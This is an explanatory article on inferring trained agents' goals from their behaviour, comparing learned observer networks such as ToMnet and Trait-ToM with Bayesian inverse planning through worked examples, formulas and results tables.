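# Observer networks that learn to predict trained agents' goals

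## Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour

An observer network is a neural network trained on the recorded behaviour of many artificial agents to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do and which goal it will pursue. It is one of two main approaches to goal inference, the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The other, Bayesian inverse planning, calculates how an agent would act under each possible goal and compares the results with the observed agent's recorded behaviour.

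*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which an agent moves through a maze of 11 by 11 squares containing four coloured objects. Reaching any object ends the episode (one run from start to finish) and earns the agent a reward that depends on the object. An observer network called ToMnet (short for theory-of-mind network) sees a recorded episode, then predicts which object the agent will take in a new maze with the walls and objects in other places. In one recorded episode, the agent passed up a nearer object and took a long path to an orange one. ToMnet then predicted that the agent would take the orange object from every starting square in the new maze. After a different episode, in which an agent took the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet generally predicted that the agent would take whatever object was nearby.

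The difference comes from the penalty agents received for moving. Most agents lost 0.01 per move, but a fifth of them lost 0.5. The rewards for the four objects summed to 1, with nearly all of it usually on a single favourite. A detour of ten squares therefore took 0.1 from an ordinary agent and 5 from a high-penalty agent, which is more than any object was worth. A long walk indicates a strong preference, while a short walk to the green object may mean that the agent likes green or only that it avoids walking.

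### Agents, rewards and goals

In this literature, an agent is a system that interacts with an environment step by step. The state is the condition of the environment at each step (here, where the walls, the objects and the agent are), and an action is what the agent does, such as moving one square up. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and the reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy through trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time.

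Many agents also face partial observability, meaning they do not see the whole state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length survey, gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. A view of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different action. Such an agent acts on an internal estimate of where things are, and the estimate can be wrong.

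In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to others. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) says that a machine version should predict behaviour accurately and also explain why it happens, which ordinary methods for predicting trajectories cannot do.

A goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour works towards. The agents in the orange-and-green experiment saw the whole maze and computed their best routes with a planning algorithm, so their goals followed directly from their reward functions. The goal of an agent trained by reinforcement learning may differ from what its designers rewarded, because a policy that seeks something that merely coincided with the reward in training can earn just as much. In an unfamiliar environment, such an agent may use its skills to pursue the wrong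 goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure, known as goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that even a policy whose goal does not match the reward perfectly can score close to the maximum, provided that situations that distinguish the two are rare in training. An observer who knows exactly what the designers rewarded may therefore still have to watch the agent's behaviour to learn its goal.

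Researchers disagree about what counts as a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses the example of whether winning a tennis match is the same goal as winning it in under a set number of minutes. It describes a largely behavioural tradition that allows people to attribute intentions to a system wherever doing so helps to explain and predict it. Rabinowitz and colleagues take a similar view, judging a model of another agent by how useful it is for prediction and planning, and they do not require it to match the agent's internal mechanism.

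On that standard, describing some trained agents in terms of goals is justified. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with one object per maze. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had encountered. Although training had never rewarded a choice between two objects, giving each object a single score per agent was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting. For each agent, 24 scores therefore summarised most of its preferences across the 276 pairs, which is roughly what one would hope for from a description in terms of goals.

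### Why a short observation fits several goals

Probability theory gives a standard way to reason from behaviour to goals. The prior is how probable each explanation is before the observer sees any behaviour. The likelihood is how probable the observed behaviour would be if a given explanation were true. Multiplying the two for each explanation, and rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the posterior, which is how probable each explanation is after the observer has seen the behaviour.

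In the green episode, an observer who knows the population starts with an 80% probability that the agent is ordinary and 20% that it is high-cost. An ordinary agent heads for its favourite object, which is the nearest of the four about a quarter of the time, while a high-cost agent nearly always takes the nearest. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives about 0.2 for both explanations, so the posterior odds are roughly even and the observer cannot be confident that this agent will choose green again. For the long walk to the orange object, the likelihood under the high-cost explanation is close to zero, so one episode is enough to rule that explanation out.

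An agent's path is often consistent with more than one goal, and which goals it suggests depends partly on the routes the agent could have taken instead. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall stood between the starting point and goals A and B, in the upper and lower right corners. While the dot was still rounding the wall, people rated A and B about equally likely, since the path so far was essentially the shortest route to either. Once the dot had passed the wall and stepped towards one of them, the uncertainty went away. When the experimenters cut a gap in the wall but kept the dot's path the same, people rated B less likely early on, because an agent heading for B would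 have gone through the gap.

Beliefs also make goals harder to infer. A pedestrian who stops visiting a café may no longer like the coffee or may think the café has closed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) study simulated pedestrians of this kind in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* and point out that any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states.

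Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to recover a reward function from behaviour. More data helps, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can remain equally good fits even with unlimited data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why infinitely many reward functions may fit one policy in one environment. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any policy. Doubling every reward does not change what the agent does. Finally, two substantively different reward functions may make the same actions optimal in the environment where the observer saw the agent.

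How much this ambiguity matters depends on the application. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that choosing among the candidate reward functions is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same result in a given application. For instance, an observer can ignore whether all rewards are doubled, because doubling them doesn't change its predictions in any maze. Reward functions that agree only in the mazes seen so far are more of a problem, because they may lead to different predictions in a new maze.

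### Two ways to invert behaviour

An agent plans from a goal to actions, and an observer has to infer the goal from those actions. In inverse planning, a person first specifies how the environment works, which goals are possible and how agents choose actions given a goal. The observer then works out a plan for each candidate goal and finds the goal that makes the observed actions most probable.

The alternative is to learn the mapping from behaviour to prediction directly. Researchers collect episodes from many agents, hide part of each agent's behaviour, and train a network to predict the hidden part from the rest. They don't give the network a model of how agents plan. If agents that walk far for an orange object in one maze tend to do so in the next, the network can learn this from the examples.

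Rabinowitz and colleagues chose to have the observer learn its model of agents from data. Earlier work, they wrote, had relied on hand-crafted models of agents as noisy-rational planners, which mostly choose well but sometimes slip. They expected such models to become harder to write as tasks and agents grew more complex. Agents might also have systematic biases or know less about the maze than the observer does, so their behaviour could be far from optimal. The researchers also considered the classical algorithms too computationally demanding for an observer that has to keep up with an agent as it acts. A network does the heavy computation during training, so each later inference takes one quick pass. This is called amortized inference.

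Inverse planning still has an advantage over learned observers. Baker and colleagues point out that a general principle, such as the expectation that agents take efficient routes to their goals, yields predictions in new situations without many earlier observations. A learned observer has to get that expectation from data. Doering and colleagues describe a further trade-off. Inverse planning represents beliefs and desires explicitly, so one can ask what the agent would do if it believed something else, but performance can suffer when real behaviour violates the designers' assumptions. A learned observer does not need its designers to supply such assumptions, but it stores what it has learned in vectors of numbers that may not correspond to any particular belief or desire.

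The learned observer still has assumptions, which come from its training population, the distribution of agents, goals and environments that supplied its examples. The even odds in the green episode depended on high-cost agents making up a fifth of that population. If they had made up only one in a hundred, the same short walk would have been good evidence that the agent preferred green.

### Predicting actions, outcomes and goals

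An observer may predict an agent's next action, the final outcome of the episode, or the goal behind both. These tasks are easy to confuse, but doing well on one does not imply doing well on the others.

ToMnet's basic outputs are predictions about behaviour: the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object, and the successor representation, which is the discounted share of future time that the agent is expected to spend in each state. The network can make these predictions without inferring a reward function, though it may infer something close to one anyway. When Rabinowitz and colleagues forced ToMnet to summarise each agent in two numbers, agents with the same favourite object got similar numbers, even in a version trained only to predict next actions. So training on actions can lead a network to represent goals, at least in a simple maze where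 goals explain most of the differences between agents.

Accurate action predictions alone would not show that ToMnet had inferred an agent's goal. ToMnet predicted actions better than chance even when it had seen none of the agent's past episodes and so had no information about its favourite object. It had learned what nearly every agent in the population does, such as moving away from corners. This general knowledge helps considerably in mazes where agents have only a handful of possible moves.

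Final outcomes can also mislead an observer about an agent's goal. In one maze, ToMnet had evidence that the agent preferred a pink object, but the query placed the agent in a closed chamber with a blue one. The network predicted that the agent would take the blue object, since ending the episode quickly avoids the penalty for further moves. An observer who equated the outcome with the goal would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers blue.

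*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scored predictions of actions and of reasons separately, using a simulated rescue mission with hand-written agents whose true intentions were known. In one example, an engineer steps east, which fits both an engineer who clears rubble as soon as possible and one who explores every room first. Only the next move will show which. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the agent's next action and a reason behind it. For exploring agents with a long-term goal, and with no description of the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 predicted the action correctly in 65% of cases and gave a valid reason in 25%. For rubble-clearing agents with a short-term goal, and with a summary of the agent's decision rules, it instead got 40% of the actions and 75% of the reasons right. Each figure rests on only 20 cases that an expert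 scored by hand, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little, but noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable, in principle, to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result. The paper describes two internal models the AI could have of how the treatments work, both of which match everything an observer could record about treatments, blood pressure and results in the original setting. If patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the treatments score 0.2 and 0.8 under one model but 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so an observer who knows the AI's goal exactly still cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

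Claims about inferred goals are hard to check outside a simulation because records of real behaviour don't include labels for what anyone wanted or believed. Doering and colleagues argue that without such labels, nobody can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has learned a behavioural correlate of them. In a simulated maze, experimenters can look up an agent's favourite object if they built the preference in. If the agent was trained, they have to test for its preference, for example by offering it two objects and seeing which one it reaches.

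## How explicit inverse planning computes a goal

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) describes a procedure that researchers still use with few changes. The procedure starts with a list of goals the agent might have.

### From candidate goals to probabilities

The candidate goals might be the four objects in a maze. Each candidate gets a prior probability, and the priors are equal if the observer has no reason to favour one.

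Next, the observer plans for each goal by calculating the value of every state, which is the total reward along the best route from there to the goal. Every move has a negative reward until the agent reaches its goal, so good plans are short. The usual method is value iteration, which starts every state at zero and updates the values in repeated sweeps. For each state, it adds the reward for each available action to the current value of the state that action leads to, and keeps the highest total. If each move has a reward of −1, the first sweep gives every square except the goal a value of −1. The second leaves the goal's neighbours at −1 and lowers squares farther away to −2. The sweeps continue until each square's value is minus its distance from the goal.

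The observer uses these values to compute a Q-value for each action in each state. Q_g(s, a) is the total reward for an agent with goal g that takes action a in state s and then follows the best route. Baker and colleagues also allow for slips later on the route, which lowers the values.

The method assumes a Boltzmann likelihood, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q_g(s, a)). This allows for mistakes. If the observer assumed a perfect planner, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, one misstep would permanently rule out a goal. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it approaches a perfect planner. Doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.

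For each goal, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed actions and then multiplies the result by the prior:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(g) × ∏ₜ [ exp(β Q_g(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(sₜ, a′)) ]

On the left, s and a stand for the whole observed sequence of states and actions. The product runs over the steps t, and the sum runs over every action a′ available to the agent at that step. The sign ∝ means that the observer still has to rescale the results so that they sum to 1 across the goals. The observer can do this before an episode ends. For example, the program in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps one probability for each hypothesis and updates and rescales them all after every action.

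### A worked example

Suppose a corridor of nine squares has object A in square 1 and object B in square 9. An agent starts in square 5 and can step left or right. Each step reduces its reward by 1. Let β = 1.

If the agent wants A, it takes 4 steps to get there if it first steps left and 6 if it first steps right. Each step has a reward of −1, so the Q-values are −4 for left and −6 for right, and the probability of stepping left is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If the agent wants B, the Q-values swap and the probability of stepping left is 0.12.

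If the priors are equal, one step left raises the posterior for A to 0.88. The gap between the two Q-values is 2 at every square on the way, so each step left multiplies the odds for A by e², about 7.4. After k steps the odds are e^(2k), so the posterior is 0.982 after two steps and 0.998 after three. With β = 0.25, it would be only 0.82 after three steps. A step back to the right exactly cancels a step left. A step that serves two goals equally well leaves their odds unchanged, as happened in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment while the dot was still rounding the wall.

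### Inferring beliefs along with goals

The corridor calculation assumes that the agent knows where the objects are. If the agent wants A but wrongly thinks that A and B have changed places, it will walk right, and after three steps the observer will be 99.8% sure that the agent wants B.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, addressed this by inferring beliefs and desires together. In their main example, a hungry student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. A Lebanese truck is parked out of sight behind a building, and a third truck, which sells Mexican food, has not come that day. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that the student most wanted Mexican food, although the scene never showed the Mexican truck.

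The model gives the same result. It represents the student's belief as a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks and updates that belief whenever a parking spot comes into the student's view. Each truck has a reward, and each action subtracts 1 from the total reward. Each hypothesis now specifies what the student believed at the start and how much the student likes each truck. A student who liked Korean food best would have had little reason to walk past that truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed behind the building. The whole walk is probable only if the student liked Mexican food best and thought that truck might be there.

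This creates many more hypotheses. Baker and colleagues allowed seven possible rewards for each of the three trucks, which gives 343 reward functions. The model needs a plan for each one and must also combine each with every initial belief on a second grid. The plans are also harder to compute, because the best action depends on the student's beliefs as well as the student's location. A later experiment in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used three hidden food carts, two of which might be closed. That made 24 possible worlds, and the model computed a plan for each world and each initial belief.

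The 2017 paper also compared the model's inferences with 16 people's ratings of 73 food-truck scenes, and found correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student knew every truck's location scored 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs, so modelling beliefs improved agreement on desires too. A rule that used only the direction of motion, with weights fitted to the ratings, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). These figures measure agreement with people and can't show whether the inferences were correct, because the animated student had no real preferences to check them against.

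*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) distinguishes inverse planning from inverse reinforcement learning because inverse planning models hidden mental states as well as rewards.

### What the observer needs in advance

To use explicit inverse planning, someone has to supply the transition dynamics (which state follows each action), a list of goals, a planner and a noise model. When the agent's beliefs matter, the observer also needs a model of what the agent can see. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), which infers goals and beliefs jointly, defines its problem with eight components, including the possible observations and the rule that determines which observation each state produces.

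Researchers usually write the dynamics by hand. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) automated part of this work. They wrote English descriptions of game-show obstacle courses with trophies behind locked doors, then used a language model to translate the descriptions into code for an inverse planner.

The posterior only compares listed goals, so a high probability for one of them doesn't show that the true goal is on the list. Suppose the agent in the corridor is heading for an unlisted object C in square 3. By the time the agent gets there, the observer gives A a probability of 0.982. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the finite list as a limitation of its method, since the set of goals people pursue can easily be infinite.

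Planners other than value iteration can also be used. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses A*, an algorithm that searches for an efficient route from the current state to the goal. In some settings, geometry is enough to infer the goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) infers which target a person is steering towards. It gives each target a penalty that depends on how far the person's input departs from the ideal direction and strength for that target.

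The right value of β depends on the agents and the units of cost. In 2017, Baker and colleagues best matched people's judgements with β = 2.5 for the trucks and 1.5 for the carts. The steering system's designers calibrated its inference on 1,968 cursor paths with known goals, so an inverse planner may still need some behavioural data even though it does not learn to plan from examples.

### How the cost grows

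In a fixed environment, doubling the number of goals doubles the number of plans. The number grows faster when each hypothesis combines several unknowns. Chandra and colleagues used a small animated kitchen with a piece of cheese whose goal is one of two tiles and a robot whose goal is one of the tiles or neither. The robot can also have any of five attitudes to the cheese, from highly adversarial to highly helpful, which makes 30 hypotheses in total. Adding ten doors that can each be open or closed to an environment also multiplies its number of states by 1,024.

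Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call planning for every goal in advance "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems. In four domains, they timed an observer that used value iteration and the Boltzmann likelihood, and measured how often it ranked the true goal highest three quarters of the way through an episode.

| Domain | Goals | States | Planning time in advance | Time per observed step | True goal first | Chance level |
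| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.2 s | under 0.01 s | 92% | 33% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 3,326 s | 0.12 s | 33% | 33% |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 687 s | 0.27 s | 56% | 20% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 18,038 s | 0.75 s | 5% | 5% |

Nearly all the time goes into planning, and each observed step takes little computation afterwards. In the largest domain, the observer still couldn't reliably identify the goal after five hours of planning. The researchers had capped value iteration at 250,000 sampled updates, which is far too few for 10³⁰ states, so the Q-values were of little use. When they let the planner concentrate on states that would appear in the observed episodes, the observer ranked the true goal first every time in that domain. No real observer could know those states in advance, but the result suggests that the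 failure came from the planning rather than from Bayes' rule. The paper's own algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, avoids most of this computation by extending plans only as new actions arrive.

Planning is even harder when an agent's beliefs are uncertain. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that optimal planning under partial observability is intractable in general, although approximate solvers can handle some problems with millions of states.

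### Why researchers accept the cost

The output is a probability for each named goal, and one can trace any change in it to a particular action. Chandra and colleagues used this to design animations. When told that a robot was helpful, an ordinary planner produced a scene in which the robot seemed indifferent, and the posterior showed the same uncertainty. The researchers then searched for movements that raised the probability of the intended hypothesis. In one study, viewers of the resulting animations were nine times as likely as viewers of ordinary planned animations to identify the characters' relationship correctly.

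An inverse planner also needs no training set of other agents, and its users can change its assumptions directly. Ying and colleagues could change the definition of an action so that keys open only doors of a different colour, instead of doors of the same colour. The observer then has to plan again, but it needs no new episodes.

Adding a goal is even simpler. To add object C to the corridor list, the observer plans for C once, scores the steps it has already seen and rescales the probabilities. The plans for A and B stay the same. After the agent takes two steps left, A and C each have a probability of just under 0.5, and B has 0.01. This is correct because the agent's steps so far don't distinguish A from C.

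### Errors that do not look like random slips

The Boltzmann likelihood models mistakes as independent slips that are rarer the more they reduce the agent's expected return. But many real mistakes come from bad plans, which an agent may carry out without slipping.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an agent that wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It picks up one key, sets off, then has to turn back for another. People watching changed their guess to the blue gem when the agent turned back. The Boltzmann observer kept favouring a yellow gem, because it assigns substantial probability to an agent simply undoing its earlier moves. Across ten paths, six of which came from poor or failed plans, the Boltzmann observer's inferences correlated at only 0.51 with people's, compared with 0.89 for a model that assumes agents plan a limited distance ahead. This was a pilot with eight people, but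 the gap is large and has a clear explanation.

Irreversible mistakes are worse because they can make the observer rule out the agent's true goal. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, an action that makes the goal permanently unreachable, such as using its only key on the wrong door, has a Q-value of minus infinity. The formula then gives that action zero probability under the true goal. Discounting future rewards keeps the Q-value finite, but the mistake can still count against the true goal.

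Lowering β makes the observer more tolerant of every kind of error, but the observer also learns less from good moves. A richer set of goals can work better. In 2007, Baker and colleagues found that a model with one fixed goal per agent had a correlation of at most 0.83 with people's judgements, while a model that let the goal change partway reached 0.98. In a 2009 experiment, Baker and colleagues showed people agents that repeatedly took a detour through the same point and asked which route the agents would take from a new starting place. The predictions of a model that allowed subgoals correlated strongly with people's answers (0.96), while those of the fixed-goal model showed almost no correlation (−0.03). A long enough list of subgoals can explain any path, so the prior has to make complicated goals less probable to prevent overfitting.

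The richer models also fail to explain some paths. In five of the food-truck scenes, the student took the longer way around to look behind the building, which no combination of beliefs and desires in the model could justify. These scenes produced most of the largest errors in the 2011 results, and the 2017 analysis excluded them.

Another response is to model the source of the errors. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one Boltzmann distribution for the choice of plan and another for its execution, so an agent can choose a poor route and follow it precisely. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models errors that arise because an agent attends to only part of its surroundings. Its method reliably recovered the biases of simulated drivers, but only with their rewards known in advance. An observer inferring a goal would not know the rewards, so it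 would have to work out both the bias and the goal from the same behaviour.

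## How an observer network is built and trained

The designers of an observer network have to choose which agents to record, what input the network gets and what it must predict, but they don't have to specify how the agents plan. Several later designs build on the choices that Rabinowitz and colleagues made for ToMnet.

### One training example

In ToMnet's experiments with trained agents, each maze has four coloured objects that end the episode and a fifth, the subgoal, that does not. An agent gets a reward of 1 for the subgoal and 1 for its preferred object, and loses 0.005 per move. The agents come from three species, each with a shared design but individual parameters that vary. Blind agents cannot see the maze. The other two species see a five-by-five area around them, and only one of these has a memory.

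To make a training example, a program picks an agent, such as a sighted one that has a memory and prefers the pink object. It runs the agent in four randomly generated mazes and records every step. These recordings are the familiarization episodes. The program then runs the same agent in a fifth maze and cuts that recording at a random step. The observer network receives the four familiarization episodes, the fifth recording up to the cut, and the state of the maze at the cut, called the query state. It has to predict what the agent did next.

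Each recorded step is a stack of 11-by-11 grids. One grid marks the walls, one marks the agent, each object has its own, and five more encode which of the five possible actions (four moves and staying put) the agent took. The grids show the whole maze even when the agent saw only a small window, and they don't mark which squares the agent could see. The network never receives the agent's reward function, policy, parameters or species. It also gets no identifier for looking up an agent from an earlier example, so it has to work from the recordings each time.

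ToMnet's training and test sets each contained 120 agents, made from only 30 separately trained networks. The researchers trained each network to prefer one object, then made three more versions by swapping the object grids in its input, so that an agent that had learned to walk to the blue object now walked to the pink one. They also kept only the 20 best-scoring agents from every 33 training runs, so neither set included the least competent ones.

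### The three modules

The character net reads each familiarization episode separately. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a grid, processes each step. An LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory as it moves through a sequence, then reads the steps in order and outputs eight numbers. Adding these outputs across episodes gives the character embedding:

e_char = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

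Here τⱼ is the j-th familiarization episode and f is the character net, which uses the same weights for every episode.

The mental-state net, g, does a similar job for the current episode up to the step before the query:

e_mental = g(τ_current, e_char)

The mental-state embedding is much larger, with 32 numbers for every square of the maze. That leaves room to record where things happened, such as which parts the agent has already explored. If the cut falls at the start of the episode, there is nothing to summarise, so the embedding is all zeros.

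The prediction net copies the character embedding to every square, stacks it with the mental-state embedding and the query state, and passes the stack through another convolutional network. Several small output networks, called heads, turn that network's output into predictions. Training adjusts all three modules together to improve those predictions, and nobody specifies what any of the eight numbers in the character embedding should mean.

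### Why the character net adds episodes together

A sum of eight-number vectors is still eight numbers long, so the prediction net can work with any number of familiarization episodes. With no episodes, the embedding is zero. In experiments with agents that used a planning algorithm, the researchers randomly varied the number of episodes from zero up to five or ten. With trained agents, they always supplied four.

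Summing also discards the order of episodes. An agent that took orange, orange and then green gets the same embedding as one that took green, orange and then orange, so the observer would miss a change of preference between episodes. This doesn't matter in ToMnet's experiments, because each agent's reward function is fixed and no agent remembers earlier episodes. The order of steps within an episode can still affect the embedding, because the LSTM processes them in sequence.

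Adding also lets evidence accumulate, since four identical episodes produce an embedding four times as large as one episode does. An inverse planner accumulates evidence similarly, because multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Later, *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) and *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) averaged the episode vectors instead. Averaging keeps the embedding on the same scale regardless of the number of episodes. However, four identical episodes then produce the same embedding as one, so the embedding no longer shows how much evidence it is based on.

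### Outputs and losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. ToMnet's loss has three parts with equal weight:

L_action = −log π̂(aₜ)

L_consumption = −Σₖ log p̂(cₖ)

L_SR = −Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) log ŜR_γ(s)

Hats mark the network's predictions. The first part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the agent's next action, aₜ. It is 0.11 if the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if the network gave it 0.5.

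The second part treats each object k separately, with a yes-or-no variable cₖ that records whether the agent consumed it by the end of the episode.

The third part concerns the successor representation. To compute the true representation, the program follows the agent from the query state onwards and gives the current step a weight of 1, the next step γ, the one after that γ², and so on. It then adds up the weights for each square and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between this map and the predicted one, which is smallest when the two match. ToMnet predicts three maps, with γ at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. When γ is 0.5, about three quarters of the weight falls on the current step and the next, while at 0.99 a step 50 moves away still has 60% of the current step's weight.

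The researchers measured what each module contributed by training versions of ToMnet without it. These are the losses on the 120 test agents:

| Version | Next action | Objects consumed | Successor representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

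An action loss of 0.73 means the network typically gave a probability of 0.48 to the action the agent took, compared with 0.33 without either net and 0.2 for an even guess among five actions. Both nets improve action predictions. The character net provides nearly all of the improvement in object predictions, which makes sense if an agent's preference shows mainly in where its earlier episodes ended. When the researchers shuffled the character embeddings in the full network, so that each agent's predictions used another agent's embedding, the object loss rose to 0.78. This was worse than having neither net, so the network's object predictions depended heavily on what it had inferred about each agent.

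### What the outputs can express about a goal

Training encourages ToMnet to represent an agent's goal only where doing so improves its predictions, because the loss has no term for the agent's reward function or even its favourite object. Each head's output gives only partial information about the goal.

The action head predicts only the next step, which is often consistent with several goals. Its errors are also hard to interpret, because the planning agents chose at random between equally good moves. If the favourite object lay up and to the right with no walls in between, even an observer given the correct goal could do no better than assign each move a probability of 0.5. Its loss would be 0.69, about the same as ToMnet's average for trained agents.

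The consumption head's output is the closest to a description of the agent's goal, but it only predicts what will happen in one particular maze. Because it makes a separate prediction for each object, it can predict that an agent will take the subgoal and then pink, or run out of time and take nothing. It has no output for anything outside its list of objects. It also doesn't directly predict an agent's second choice. Finding out what the agent would take if pink were unavailable requires querying the network with a maze where pink is out of reach.

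The successor representation doesn't depend on the list of objects. If an agent kept returning to an empty corner, the map could show this even if every consumption probability stayed low. But the map describes locations in one maze. It can't distinguish an agent that wants to be in the corner from one that is searching there for something else.

To find ToMnet's estimate of an agent's preference, a reader has to compare its predictions across many query mazes or look for the preference in the character embedding. Rabinowitz and colleagues later made the embeddings easier to interpret by adding a penalty on the information in them. They also added a head that predicts the agent's beliefs.

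### General and agent-specific knowledge

ToMnet's training is a form of meta-learning, in which the network learns from many agents how to learn quickly about a new one. Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish a "general theory of mind", held in the network's weights, from an "agent-specific" one, held in the embeddings. The weights store what agents in the population have in common. They stay fixed after training, so only the embeddings change when the network observes a new agent.

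The population of agents determines what the observer stores in its weights and what it stores in the character embedding. If all agents receive the same small penalty per move, the weights can store the fact that agents avoid detours. If some receive a much higher penalty, as in the experiment with the orange and green objects, the character embedding also has to carry information about the penalty. If every agent preferred pink, the observer could predict that preference from its weights alone, and training would not push the character net to learn how preferences for other colours show up in behaviour.

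To give each ToMnet its general knowledge, the researchers trained it on two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in total, except in one simple warm-up experiment. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relays an objection from the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed this many samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned in the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a fair criticism of ToMnet as a model of infants. The amount of data is a less serious problem for engineering, because the rest of each recording provides the correct answer and nobody has to label it. Training the agents also took a lot of computation, as each trained for more than 100 million steps before ToMnet observed it.

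### Letting the embedding set the weights

In ToMnet, the character embedding is one more input to a prediction net whose weights are the same for every agent. Nguyen and colleagues wanted an agent's character to have a more direct influence. Their observer, Trait-ToM, contains a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. It converts the character embedding into the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ of two layers in the predictor:

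h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

e_pred = W₂h + b₂

Here x is a set of features computed from the current state and the mental-state embedding, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and e_pred feeds the output heads. Because the agent's traits now multiply the features, the same feature can make a turn more likely for one agent and less likely for another. ToMnet can represent such interactions in its deeper layers, but it has to learn them from examples.

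The researchers compared the two observers on 32 types of hand-written agents, each of which fetches a key and takes it to a door of its preferred colour. Some agents search at random, while others guess where the object is, go there, and guess again if it is missing. At every step, an agent's intention is to find something, go to it or pick it up. Both observers were given three familiarization episodes and had about the same number of parameters. In one condition they trained on all the agent types mixed together. In two others they trained on one type at a time, without returning to earlier types. The figures below are percentages of intentions predicted correctly.

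| Training order | Agents tested | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed | Random searchers | 88.1 | 91.0 |
| Mixed | Guessing searchers | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| Guessing searchers first | Random searchers | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| Guessing searchers first | Guessing searchers | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Random searchers first | Random searchers | 36.6 | 47.3 |
| Random searchers first | Guessing searchers | 46.6 | 54.6 |

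Trait-ToM was better in every row, by 2 to 11 points. Results varied by up to 4 points between training runs, so the gains in the third and fourth rows could be noise, but those in the last two are clearly real. Gains in predicting next actions were smaller, at 1 to 1.5 points with mixed training. They came mostly from steps where the agent turned, which depend more on its search strategy and field of view than steps straight ahead do. The order of training mattered much more than the architecture. ToMnet lost 52 points on random searchers when it was trained on them first and then on other types, and Trait-ToM lost 44.

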